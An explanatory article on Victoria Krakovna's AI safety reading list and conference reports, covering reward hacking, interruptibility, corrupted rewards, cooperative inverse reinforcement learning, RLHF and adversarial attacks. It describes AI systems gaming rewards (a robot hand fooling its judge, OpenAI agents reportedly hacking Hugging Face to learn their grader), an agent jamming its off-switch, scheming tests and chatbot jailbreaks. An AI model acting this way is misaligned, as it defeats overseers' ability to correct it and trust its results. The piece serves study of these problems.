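# Victoria Krakovna's AI safety reading list and conference reports

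## Krakovna, the blog and AI safety in 2015 and 2016

Victoria Krakovna researches AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm their builders didn't intend. She works at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Since 2016 she has kept a public reading list for newcomers to the field, first published as *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016). Between 2015 and 2019 she also wrote reports highlighting talks and papers relevant to safety at machine learning conferences, including NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

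### From statistics to DeepMind

Krakovna finished her doctorate in Harvard's statistics department in September 2016. Her dissertation, *Building Interpretable Models* (2016), was about making a model's predictions understandable to the people who rely on them. She wrote that statisticians had thought about this for a long time, but machine learning researchers had only recently begun to take it seriously. She built one classifier from scratch to show which features of the data drove its predictions, and simplified the training of an existing, fairly transparent model. She also combined recurrent neural networks, then the standard tool for speech recognition and translation, with an older statistical model that was easier to interpret. She justified the work partly on safety grounds, arguing that accidents become harder to avoid as systems become more autonomous, and that people need to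 be able to trace a bad prediction to its cause.

In *Victoria Krakovna*, an undated Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile, she traced her interest in AI safety to the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in sound reasoning and, often, in humanity's long-term future. That interest led her to co-found FLI in 2014. Organising its events introduced her to AI researchers and drew her thesis towards machine learning. She joined DeepMind's safety team after her doctorate, and by January 2017 she gave her affiliation as "FLI / DeepMind" in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, her slides from an FLI meeting in California. She said in the profile that her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless", since it addressed general AI before anyone had built it.

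The Future of Life Institute still lists Krakovna as a board member and as a research scientist at DeepMind. She is one of 23 core contributors to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's long paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). She has also posted recent work on the forum LessWrong that tests models for scheming, which means deliberately working around the safety measures people have put in place. One set of experiments checks whether a model would sabotage its own safeguards if given the opportunity.

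The blog, which she called Deep Safety in the late 2010s, was a personal site. The name is presumably a play on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. It always covered other subjects besides safety. *Media channels*, a directory on AISafety.com, describes a mix of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), rationality and personal productivity, and dates the last post on AI to 2023. An April 2024 post that Krakovna linked from the blog is about moving out of a shared house. Many readers probably found the safety posts elsewhere, because the Future of Life Institute republished them under the spelling Viktoriya Krakovna. Its archive for that name holds 25 posts, the latest from June 2019.

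### A robot that makes coffee

Readers of the posts need a small technical vocabulary. Most of it comes from reinforcement learning, which Krakovna in 2016 considered the most promising framework for building artificial agents.

A household robot could learn to make its owner's morning coffee through reinforcement learning, without anyone programming the steps. The robot observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, training adjusts the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make the expected total reward as large as possible. That total is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T is the reward at the last. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. It might give 10 points when the robot's camera registers a full cup on the table and deduct 1 point for every minute taken. A robot that brews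 a fresh cup in five minutes would then score 5.

The sum doesn't include whether the coffee is fresh. A robot that finds yesterday's cup by the sink, full and cold, and puts it on the table within a minute scores 9. This is called reward gaming or reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer intended. In the extreme case, wireheading, the agent tampers with the source of the reward, here perhaps the camera. Real cases are older than deep learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Krakovna later compiled a database of such cases, and she is often best known for it, according to *Paradigms of AI alignment*, a Tufts University talk announcement. The problem has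 grown with the systems. A post on Krakovna's LessWrong page describes an episode in July 2026 in which a thousand of OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how their grader worked.

One response is value learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of following a fixed, hand-written reward function. For example, in inverse reinforcement learning, a robot could watch its owner make coffee and infer the reward function that would explain the owner's behavior. It might infer that the owner cares more about fresh beans than speed and doesn't want the grinder running while the baby is asleep. But if the owner drinks black coffee all week because the milk has run out, the robot will learn the wrong preference. In her Asilomar slides, Krakovna credited the researcher Owain Evans with the general form of this worry, that human actions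 are often inconsistent and suboptimal, so the inference has to allow for human biases.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a neural network may classify a picture of an empty cup as a full one after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The problem extends beyond computer vision when a network supplies an agent's reward. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that reward functions will need learned concepts, and that an agent can exploit a learned concept with this flaw.

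An agent is interruptible if it does not learn to resist or seek being switched off. Suppose the owner of a coffee-making robot presses a button on half of mornings that sends it back to its dock, where it scores 0. A robot that makes coffee as usual then averages 2.5 points. A robot that first spends a minute jamming the button always finishes, in six minutes, and scores 4. The higher score gives the robot a reason to jam the button, without any malice.

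Whether an agent learns this in training depends on the learning method. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a collaboration between DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, formally defined the property. Krakovna noted in the reading list that the paper showed off-policy agents to be more interruptible than on-policy ones. An on-policy learner values an action by what it did afterwards, including forced trips to the dock, so it values jamming at 4 and not jamming at 2.5. An off-policy learner values an action by the best available continuation, so not jamming is still worth 5 and jamming only wastes a minute.

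A robot that plans ahead is still a worry. Taylor et al. (2016) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running so that it can carry out its task. A robot with a good enough model of the button could work out for itself that it can't deliver coffee while docked.

### A scattered literature

In early 2016, writing on these problems was scattered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of very advanced AI, issued its papers as in-house technical reports; *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) was the eighth that year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written a book, *Superintelligence*. Other arguments appeared in blog posts and on forums, and "Concrete Problems" had two co-authors who had first written about safety informally.

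Within machine learning, Amodei and colleagues found a sizable body of work on safe exploration and on how systems handle unfamiliar data, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. They noted that, outside the field, engineers had formally verified the entire US federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, though the methods often do not carry over to modern machine learning. They also cited a proposal, more than twenty years old, to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans.

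A keyword search would not have connected these pieces, because the communities used different names for related ideas. What "Concrete Problems" called negative side effects had earlier been discussed informally as "low impact agents". Even specialists had to combine several sources. When Mallah (2017) surveyed safety research for FLI, he borrowed heavily from two MIRI agendas, from "Concrete Problems" and from an earlier FLI document, and took comments from fifteen people, including Krakovna. A student starting alone would have struggled to do the same, so a short annotated list was a sensible thing to offer.

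### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did more than any other paper in 2015 and 2016 to restate the subject for machine learning researchers. It covered only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers deliberately set aside superintelligence because they thought accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Announcing the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) more bluntly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

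The authors illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess should not shut its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, although it cannot ask the owner about every object.
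- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. The third arises when the objective is correct but checking it often would take too many resources. The last two can occur even with a correct objective, because the system has learned from too little data or the wrong data.

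"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restates the problem of side effects as a search for a penalty to subtract from the reward, because a programmer cannot directly optimise "do no incidental damage". The simplest candidate is d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state, but a robot under that penalty would resist every change, including changes made by people. A better candidate compares the future the robot is bringing about with the future in which it had stood still. This removes changes that would have happened anyway, but standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The paper proposes a starter experiment in which an agent moves a block through a room full of vases, which are rearranged every time, to see whether it learns to avoid breaking them without an explicit instruction. A graduate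 student could begin on that within a week, and the paper was meant roughly to make such work possible. It solves none of its five problems, and it describes its ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary.

In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), Krakovna promptly welcomed the agenda as a milestone in setting concrete research objectives. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), posted in July, introduced eight lines of research meant to highlight machine learning topics that already looked tractable, and explained how they related to the Google-led agenda.

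### Near-term and long-term safety

In her posts, Krakovna sorts AI safety problems by when they are likely to cause harm. Near-term safety covers the faults of existing systems, such as unfair decisions, weak security and opaque reasoning. Long-term safety covers what might go wrong with much more capable future systems, above all whether they will pursue what people value. The division mattered socially in 2015 and 2016 because researchers could work on fairness without holding any view about superintelligence, and many preferred to do so. At NIPS 2015, a symposium that Krakovna helped to organise had separate panels on near-term impacts and the arrival of general AI.

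The line is much less sharp when used to sort technical problems. Krakovna judged the problems in "Concrete Problems" relevant to both sides, "from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications". Olah presented all five as long-term research questions that were minor for the moment, while OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a notice published the day before, called them "very practical" and said some were already appearing in OpenAI's software for training agents. Both descriptions are fair, because a boat in a video game and a future system running a power grid can fail through the same gap between what the system is rewarded for and what its designers intended, though the damage would differ.

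### How a machine learning conference works

Machine learning researchers more often publish finished work as conference papers than as journal articles, unlike researchers in many other sciences. *Highlights of NIPS 2016* describes NIPS as one of the field's two top conferences. Researchers submit full papers, reviewers score them, and the accepted papers form the main track. For the 2015 meeting in Montreal, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Brief review NIPS 2015* reported 1,838 submissions and 10,625 reviews, nearly six for each paper. The organisers accepted 403 papers, about 22%.

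Few of those papers get a long talk. The particle physicist Tim Head, a newcomer, wrote in *A Physicist at NIPS2015* that most of the speaking time went to "spotlights", three-minute advertisements for selected posters. About a hundred posters were on display from seven until eleven on each of four successive nights. Authors stood beside their posters and answered questions, and Head liked being able to ask naive ones without a room full of experts listening.

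NIPS also holds symposia and workshops, which have a different route of entry from the main track. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2015*, symposia present a single broad theme to the main audience, and workshops are an informal forum for open questions. There were three symposia and thirty-eight workshops that year. People other than the conference organisers run the workshops, many of them at the same time, so a small group with a new subject can hold a workshop long before it can fill a session of the main track.

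The main track mattered more for AI safety than its share of the timetable would suggest. Krakovna described the field in her FLI profile as growing more mainstream within AI but "still somewhat controversial", and critics usually complained that it was vague. An accepted paper was a good answer to that complaint, because reviewers with no particular stake in safety had judged the work by the ordinary standards of the discipline. It also reached a large audience. In her first conference report, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015), Krakovna noted that the conference had 400 papers and almost 4,000 people, so most attendees had come to learn and socialise. But the safety discussion she described that year took place mainly in the symposium, where organisers invite the speakers. It is good evidence that prominent researchers were curious about safety,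 but it doesn't show that safety papers were passing peer review.

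## What the reading list contains and how it was chosen

The copy of Krakovna's list on FLI's website is dated 29 February 2016, but it includes "Concrete Problems", from June 2016, and nine entries from 2017, so Krakovna or FLI must have revised the page without changing its date. An online bibliography by Pablo Stafforini dates the version on Krakovna's own blog to 19 October 2017. That version describes the subject as "long-term AI safety" rather than just "the field", as in the FLI copy, and directs readers to "AI Safety Resources" for the latest list. *Self-study*, an undated directory of courses and reading lists, lists it under a third title, "AI Alignment Resources".

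The FLI copy is therefore good evidence of what Krakovna recommended in 2017, but not of what the list contained in February 2016. The dates of the entries give some idea of what changed. Eight of the ten pieces on why safety matters date from 2014 or 2015, before the list first went up. Only two of the eighteen technical papers are from those years, and most were written after the list appeared.

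### Forty-one entries

The list starts with ten pieces on the motivation for AI safety, sorted by audience. The four for a popular audience include a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz and Tim Urban's long essay on the blog Wait But Why, which Krakovna recommended partly for its "cute hand-drawn diagrams". The six for technical readers include three items by Stuart Russell and Krakovna's own essay "AI risk without an intelligence explosion", which argues that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself should still think about safety. That was probably the right essay for sceptical machine learning researchers, who might otherwise have rejected the whole subject because they doubted its most dramatic scenario.

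Eight technical overviews follow. Four are research agendas or surveys of priorities, including "Concrete Problems" and two documents from MIRI. The overviews also include the oldest entry on the list, Steve Omohundro's "The basic AI drives" (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources whatever objective their designers give them.

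Krakovna arranged the technical papers by problem:

- Value learning has five papers, including one by Owain Evans and co-authors on inferring the preferences of people who act inconsistently.
- Reward gaming and wireheading have four.
- Interruptibility has four, under a heading it shares with corrigibility, the broader property of not resisting correction by one's makers.
- Scalable oversight has two.
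- "Other" has three, on limiting an AI system's impact, on containing it, and on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

The last part lists five collections for readers who want more, including the bibliography of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Paul Christiano's blog on AI control.

Thirteen of the eighteen technical papers have an annotation, usually a sentence long. The best ones help a reader decide how to approach the paper. Krakovna called Armstrong and Levinstein's paper on low impact "intractable but enlightening", so a student would know to read it for the definition rather than try to implement it. For "Should robots be obedient?" she gave the paper's argument, that "blind obedience can get in the way of learning human preferences". Others help only people who already know the subject.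 Her note on logical induction describes the paper as a computable algorithm for the logical induction problem, but doesn't explain what that problem is.

### From a talk to a theorem

A student interested in reward hacking could begin with Russell's talk "The long-term future of AI" (2015), which Krakovna recommended for its account of why AI researchers should think about safety and of common misconceptions. The student could then read "Concrete Problems", which introduces reward hacking as a defined research problem. The first paper listed under reward gaming is *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues. It cites "Concrete Problems" for the point that corrupted rewards will be a problem for quite limited systems as well as very capable ones.

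One of its examples is a boat in an experiment by Amodei and Clark, which is also on the list. The boat circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and got a high score but lost every race. Another example is an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

Everitt and colleagues treat both as the same kind of error. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only the observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where C_s is that state's corruption function. In most states C_s does not change the reward, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

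Their first theorem is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, suppose the robot has 100 minutes to divide between showering and baking cakes, and its sensor reads 1 during both. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 a minute and showering 0. In another, showering is worth 1 and baking 0. The readings are identical, so the robot will act the same way in both worlds. If it spends k minutes in the shower, it loses k points in the first world and 100 − k in the second. One of those losses must be at least 50, which is half of the most that any robot could lose.

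The general proof pairs every world with another in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. An agent's expected true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Their second negative result is more worrying, because agents that reasoned explicitly about possible corruption could suffer nearly the maximum regret even under favorable assumptions. Some states were certainly free of corruption, only a limited number of the rest were corrupt, and the environment had no traps and plenty of states with a high true reward.

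They had two partial remedies. One is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it. An ordinary reinforcement learner can learn the value of being in the shower only by going there, where its sensor is broken, but a robot that also learns from stories about how people behave can check the sensor's reading against them. The other remedy, quantilisation, is to choose at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. If 100 rooms look good and one of them is corrupt, a random choice lands on the corrupt room 1% of the time. A robot that always goes for the highest reading will always end up there if the corrupt reading is the highest. Quantilisation works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

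In her annotation, Krakovna describes the first half of the paper as "a proof that RL agents cannot overcome reward corruption". This is too strong because she omits the theorem's condition that any corruption is possible, though she does mention extra information as a remedy.

The model also assumes there is a true reward to compare with. A later DeepMind post that Krakovna worked on (2020) shows how hard that reward can be to determine. A simulated robot that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another flipped the first block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face. This was plainly a failure, but AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol was just as unexpected, and people admired it. DeepMind placed such solutions on a spectrum and acknowledged that there was no objective way to separate the bad ones from the good.

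### What Krakovna left out

Krakovna chose the entries for "relevance and/or brevity" and did not mean the list to be comprehensive. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a whole book, so it could only have qualified on relevance. The list is much shorter than the map of the field that Mallah prepared for FLI in January 2017, which has more than 430 numbered references and headings as narrow as "Detailed Audit Trails". A funder could use that map to look for gaps, but it is a bad place to start learning about the field.

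In a note below the technical papers, Krakovna says that she left out "less neglected areas of the field", and names safe exploration, distributional shift, adversarial examples and interpretability. A problem is neglected when few people work on it relative to its importance, so leaving a topic out did not imply that it was unimportant. Presumably she thought that a newcomer's attention would do more good where there were fewer researchers, and that the busier topics were easy enough to find. She directs readers to "Concrete Problems" and the CHAI bibliography for references. Her judgement matched the imbalance that Amodei and colleagues had found in existing work. Interpretability had been the subject of her own dissertation, so she did not leave it out through ignorance or dislike.

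The exclusions kept the list short enough to finish. A student might read its eighteen papers in a few weeks, whereas a list on adversarial examples alone could have been longer. The exclusions also left unfashionable work, such as the papers on off-switches, where readers would see it.

But a beginner who read only the list would have gotten an unbalanced view of AI safety, because it had no papers devoted to two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems." These were among the easier problems for a machine learning student to start on, because they had established methods to build on and more supervisors knew those methods. The topics also overlap. Adversarial examples can fool a learned reward, so someone studying reward gaming needs to know about them.

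Krakovna did not keep these topics apart in her research. In November 2017, a month after the dated blog version of the list, she and her DeepMind colleagues released a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The paper covers interruptibility, side effects and reward gaming, as well as safe exploration, distributional shift and adversaries.

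### The case for a portfolio

Krakovna's preference for neglected work fits a more general argument she made in August 2017 in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Nobody knows how advanced AI systems will be designed or what objectives they will have, so every long-term safety project depends on a guess. If all the research teams make the same guess and it is wrong, most of their work may be useless, but some teams are more likely to be right if they make different reasonable guesses.

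She discussed one guess at most length: how similar future systems will be to present ones. If general AI is based on reinforcement learning, it will probably game its rewards as today's agents do, only more cleverly, and experiments on today's agents will be useful. If it is based on something else, there is more reason to work out safety properties from first principles. Krakovna thought safety researchers in industry tended towards the first view and MIRI towards the second. She added that experiments might teach general lessons even if future systems turned out to be different.

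Researchers also disagreed about how to tell a system what people want. Krakovna suggested mixing methods. Designers might directly state preferences that are obvious and stable, such as breathable air, and leave contested ideas such as fairness to more abstract methods. The descriptions would overlap, since air pollution is also a kind of harm, so a system that missed one might catch the other. Similarly, she wanted some people to define concepts directly and others to have systems learn them from data. The low-impact paper is an extreme case of direct definition, breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. Krakovna did not expect that approach to work alone, but she thought it could show what the learned version was meant to approximate.

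Krakovna called MIRI's work "somewhat controversial" but defended it as worthwhile because it was based on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also credited FLI's grants with bringing in researchers from different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of awarding grants by lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter.

It is hard to judge which assumptions are "reasonable". An investor divides money among assets according to their expected returns, but Krakovna gave no way to estimate how likely an assumption is, or to decide when a small field has spread itself too thin. A team that works on an unlikely assumption to protect the rest of the field may give up five years of other work. The argument is easier to accept for a reading list, because a reader can try out an unfamiliar assumption in an afternoon.

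The list covers both ends of the similarity question, from logical induction to a boat race in a video game. It also has the gaps that Krakovna complained about. She thought work on wireheading was too abstract and needed more experiments, but of the list's four entries on reward gaming, only the boat race is mainly an experiment. She also wanted more people to study AI systems made of separately trained parts that check one another, but the list has no technical paper on such systems. Eric Drexler had done most of the work on them, and the recent part was available only on request.

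### Eight years later

The 2025 safety plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because three of the five people who wrote the corrupted-reward paper, Everitt, Krakovna and Shane Legg, also worked on the plan. But the reading list is one researcher's list for beginners, while the plan is a company document with thirty authors, so some of the differences come from their purposes and not from changes in the field.

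Three of the four topics that Krakovna left out in 2017 are now prominent. Shah and colleagues give interpretability a section of about ten pages, though they call the research "still quite nascent" and say it has not yet made possible the uses they most want, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned. Distributional shift and adversarial inputs are part of what they call robust training, which means finding situations where a model behaves badly and training it on those. Safe exploration has no section of its own. Exploration comes up mainly as something to limit, since a model that explores less is less likely to discover reward hacks but also less likely to find creative solutions, which is much the same trade-off that quantilisation made in 2017.

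Interruptibility is no longer a heading. The 2017 papers on it were about how to build an agent with no reason to resist its off-switch. Shah and colleagues propose training models to check with the user before important irreversible actions, and to pause if the user is unexpectedly unhappy. In case that training fails, their second line of defence treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access, logging what it does, and containing it in a sandbox. The 2017 list had one paper on containment, under "Other".

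The largest addition is misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm. The DeepMind plan concentrates on two risks, with about 14 pages on misuse and 38 on misalignment, in which a model knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The 2017 list had no heading for misuse among its technical papers. The agents in those papers performed tasks such as racing boats and doing backflips, which had little potential for misuse.

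Mathematical theory of the kind MIRI did has moved the other way. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want protections that engineers can add quickly to current training methods. They describe agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, as a long-term bet worth funding but outside their main plan. In the terms of Krakovna's portfolio, DeepMind works mostly on the similarity side and hopes others will work on the alternative.

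Scalable oversight, the smallest named category in 2017, has grown the most, largely because of one of its two papers. "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", by Christiano, Leike and co-authors, offered a way to teach goals that are hard to write down, such as doing a backflip. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, scores each clip, and training adjusts the network to match the person's choices. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the model estimates the probability that the person prefers the first clip as e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). With scores of 3 and 1, that is about 88%. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.

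The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback and became a standard way to train chatbots, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. Its main weakness appeared early, in an OpenAI experiment where a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judge as if it had succeeded.

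Such mistakes are easier to make when the system is more capable. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, which plays better than the judge does. They propose amplified oversight, which uses AI to help with the judging. Two copies of a model might criticise each other's answers in front of a person, each trained to point out flaws the person would have missed. They note that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case overseers would have to model and correct for those biases. Evans and his co-authors worked on a version of that problem in one of the value-learning papers on Krakovna's list.

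## What the conference reports recorded, 2015 to 2019

Krakovna wrote each conference report within a few weeks of the event. She went to talks and poster sessions, picked out work she thought was relevant to safety, and described it in a few sentences. She helped run three of the seven events below and spoke at two others.

### Montreal, 2015

Krakovna helped to organise Algorithms Among Us, the NIPS 2015 symposium on the social effects of machine learning, where the safety discussion consisted more of opinions than results. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had already compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and at the symposium he changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters can't see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that if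 we know nothing about the world after five years, we can't rule out general AI in twenty. That is a good answer to anyone who uses Ng's argument to dismiss the risk, though it gives no reason to think general AI is likely. Krakovna reported that Ng did think someone should work on long-term safety, even if the work didn't appeal to him.

Yann LeCun of Facebook compared progress towards general AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number hidden behind them. He expected advanced AI to be unlike humans and warned against imagining it as a person. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought the media exaggerated how close the dangers were, while researchers gave the underlying problems too little attention. He suggested working on keeping a system's goals stable, interruptibility, containment, and formal versions of thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*.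 Within a year, "Safely Interruptible Agents" had addressed interruptibility.

The panellists also disagreed about interpretability, Krakovna's subject at the time. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better transfer learning (reusing what a model has learned on one task for another) would bring that anyway. Percy Liang of Stanford answered that people outside the field need an explanation of what these systems do. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition of interpretability before anyone drew conclusions.

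Krakovna's figure of almost 4,000 attendees was accurate. A NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 3,852. She overstated the growth when she said attendance had almost doubled since 2014, because the same sheet lists 2,581 for that year, a rise of about 49%.

### Six papers in Barcelona

In October 2016 OpenAI held an "unconference", a meeting with broad topics and volunteer moderators in place of a fixed programme. Krakovna moderated the safety session with Jelena Luketina and Nate Soares of MIRI, and wrote in *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (2016) that it became an introductory question-and-answer session. Someone asked how an AI system's objective could represent the values of all humanity. The moderators answered that designers first have to get the system into the small region of possible values that is compatible with human life, and then average fairly over that region. People mostly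 notice how their values differ from other people's, so they tend to overestimate the difficulty of averaging and underestimate the difficulty of getting into the right region.

Two months later, in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) listed six papers relevant to long-term safety, four on learning rewards and two on safe exploration. Two of the six were in the main conference and the rest were in workshops.

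The best-known paper is "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person who acts as if unobserved. In the cooperative version, the person and the robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the person has a reason to teach the robot. Krakovna's example was showing a robot how to make coffee rather than letting it watch someone make coffee.

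An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose fresh beans are worth either 3 points or nothing to the owner, and the robot considers both equally likely. Fetching them from the cellar takes 4 points of effort for the owner and 2 for the robot. An owner acting alone uses the stale coffee on the counter in either case, because 3 is less than 4, so a robot that only watches learns nothing about what the beans are worth. It will use the stale coffee too, since the beans are worth 1.5 points on average and take 2 points of effort to fetch.

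An owner who likes fresh beans and knows that the robot is learning will go down to the cellar once. This loses 1 point that day, but the robot learns that the beans are worth 3 and gains 1 point every morning after. An owner who doesn't care about beans will stay upstairs, and the robot can learn from that too. The best action for teaching the robot differs from the best action for making one cup of coffee. The scheme depends on the owner teaching sensibly and the robot knowing that it is being taught.

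The other three papers on reward learning dealt with limited feedback and ways that learning from people can go wrong. Chelsea Finn and co-authors had an agent learn from limited human feedback by treating its own behaviour in situations where it had received rewards as expert demonstrations for situations where it had not. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. Such an agent may gain by influencing what it learns, for instance by steering its owner towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. A poster by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell examined the drawbacks of making robots too compliant about being switched off.

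On safe exploration, Matteo Turchetta and co-authors presented an algorithm for exploring an unknown environment without getting into situations the agent can't get out of. Zachary Lipton and co-authors worked on a problem they called the Sisyphean curse. A deep Q-network, a common kind of reinforcement learner, trains on a store of its recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes gradually disappear from the store. The network then forgets to avoid them and makes the same mistake again.

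Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second model that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent learns from its reward minus a multiple of that probability. If the multiple is 50 and the second model estimates a 10% chance of a fall at the top of the stairs, a household robot loses 5 points for going there, even if it hasn't fallen for months. Because the second model needs examples, the method suits accidents that a robot can survive and learn from, and is much less useful for a disaster that must not happen even once.

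Krakovna was pleased to find so much material but complained that most of it concerned inverse reinforcement learning. She hoped for more variety at the next NIPS and pointed to two papers from that summer's UAI, a smaller conference on uncertainty in AI. One was "Safely Interruptible Agents", and the other gave a theoretical framework for agents that learn to predict one another in games.

The six papers were a personal selection. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-sponsored one of the workshops, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. CSER counts 29 papers on AI safety there, and Krakovna listed three of them.

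### A school bus and a crocodile

ICLR 2017 was the only conference where Krakovna wrote almost entirely about near-term safety. Her report, *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017), covered attacks on neural networks and defences against them. Attackers could now print an adversarial image, photograph the printout and still fool a classifier. They could also disrupt image segmentation, the division of a scene into objects, so a self-driving car might fail to recognise pedestrians. Adversarial examples also worked on reinforcement learning agents that had finished training.

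An attacker who can't see inside a model can build a substitute, make an image that fools the substitute and hope that it also fools the real model. One paper at the conference found this unreliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. If the image made one model classify a school bus as a crocodile, the probability that another model would do the same was at most 4%. Other errors can still be dangerous, since a car that mistakes the bus for anything else may drive into it. The paper also offered a partial solution, crafting the image against several models at once, but this seemed to work well only when one of them had a similar architecture to the target.

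The defences were at an earlier stage. One added a small detector network, which caught new attacks if they were similar to or weaker than those it had trained on. Another used principal component analysis, which breaks images into patterns and ranks the patterns by how much ordinary images vary along each. Adversarial images looked normal in the first few thousand patterns but varied far more than usual in the later ones. This variation could help detect an attack but did not explain it, since adding arbitrary variation to the later patterns did not necessarily fool a model. Researchers had also scaled up adversarial training, in which a model trains on altered images, and found that larger models were more resistant.

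Krakovna's overall impression was that attacks were still ahead of defences, but defences were starting to catch up. Attacks are also still ahead for today's chatbots. At a workshop in December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described attempts to jailbreak leading models, or get them to give answers they are trained to refuse. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (FAR.AI, 2025), every model could still be jailbroken, although for some the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

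### Tokyo and Long Beach

In October 2017 Krakovna gave an overview of safety research at a symposium on AI and society in Tokyo. Most people there cared more about near-term ethics but were curious about long-term problems, and she found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI and consciousness. *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (Krakovna, 2017) describes a panel on whether long-term problems distract from near-term ones. The panellists thought both deserved work. They expected the broad lessons of safety research on current systems to apply to more advanced ones better than the details would. Safety researchers sometimes make a stronger claim than this for experiments on small agents.

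Krakovna's most quoted judgement on the state of the field comes from her report on NIPS 2017, held in Long Beach in December. In the report, which FLI dates to 3 January 2018, she wrote that near-term safety was now mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

The programme gives some support for the second half of that. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues organised a whole workshop on value alignment, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. They named three challenges: learning complex rewards that reflect people's preferences, building reliable systems, and coping with the limited information and reasoning of both machines and their users. They also invited work on distributional shift and adversarial data, so the workshop was broader than long-term safety in Krakovna's sense.

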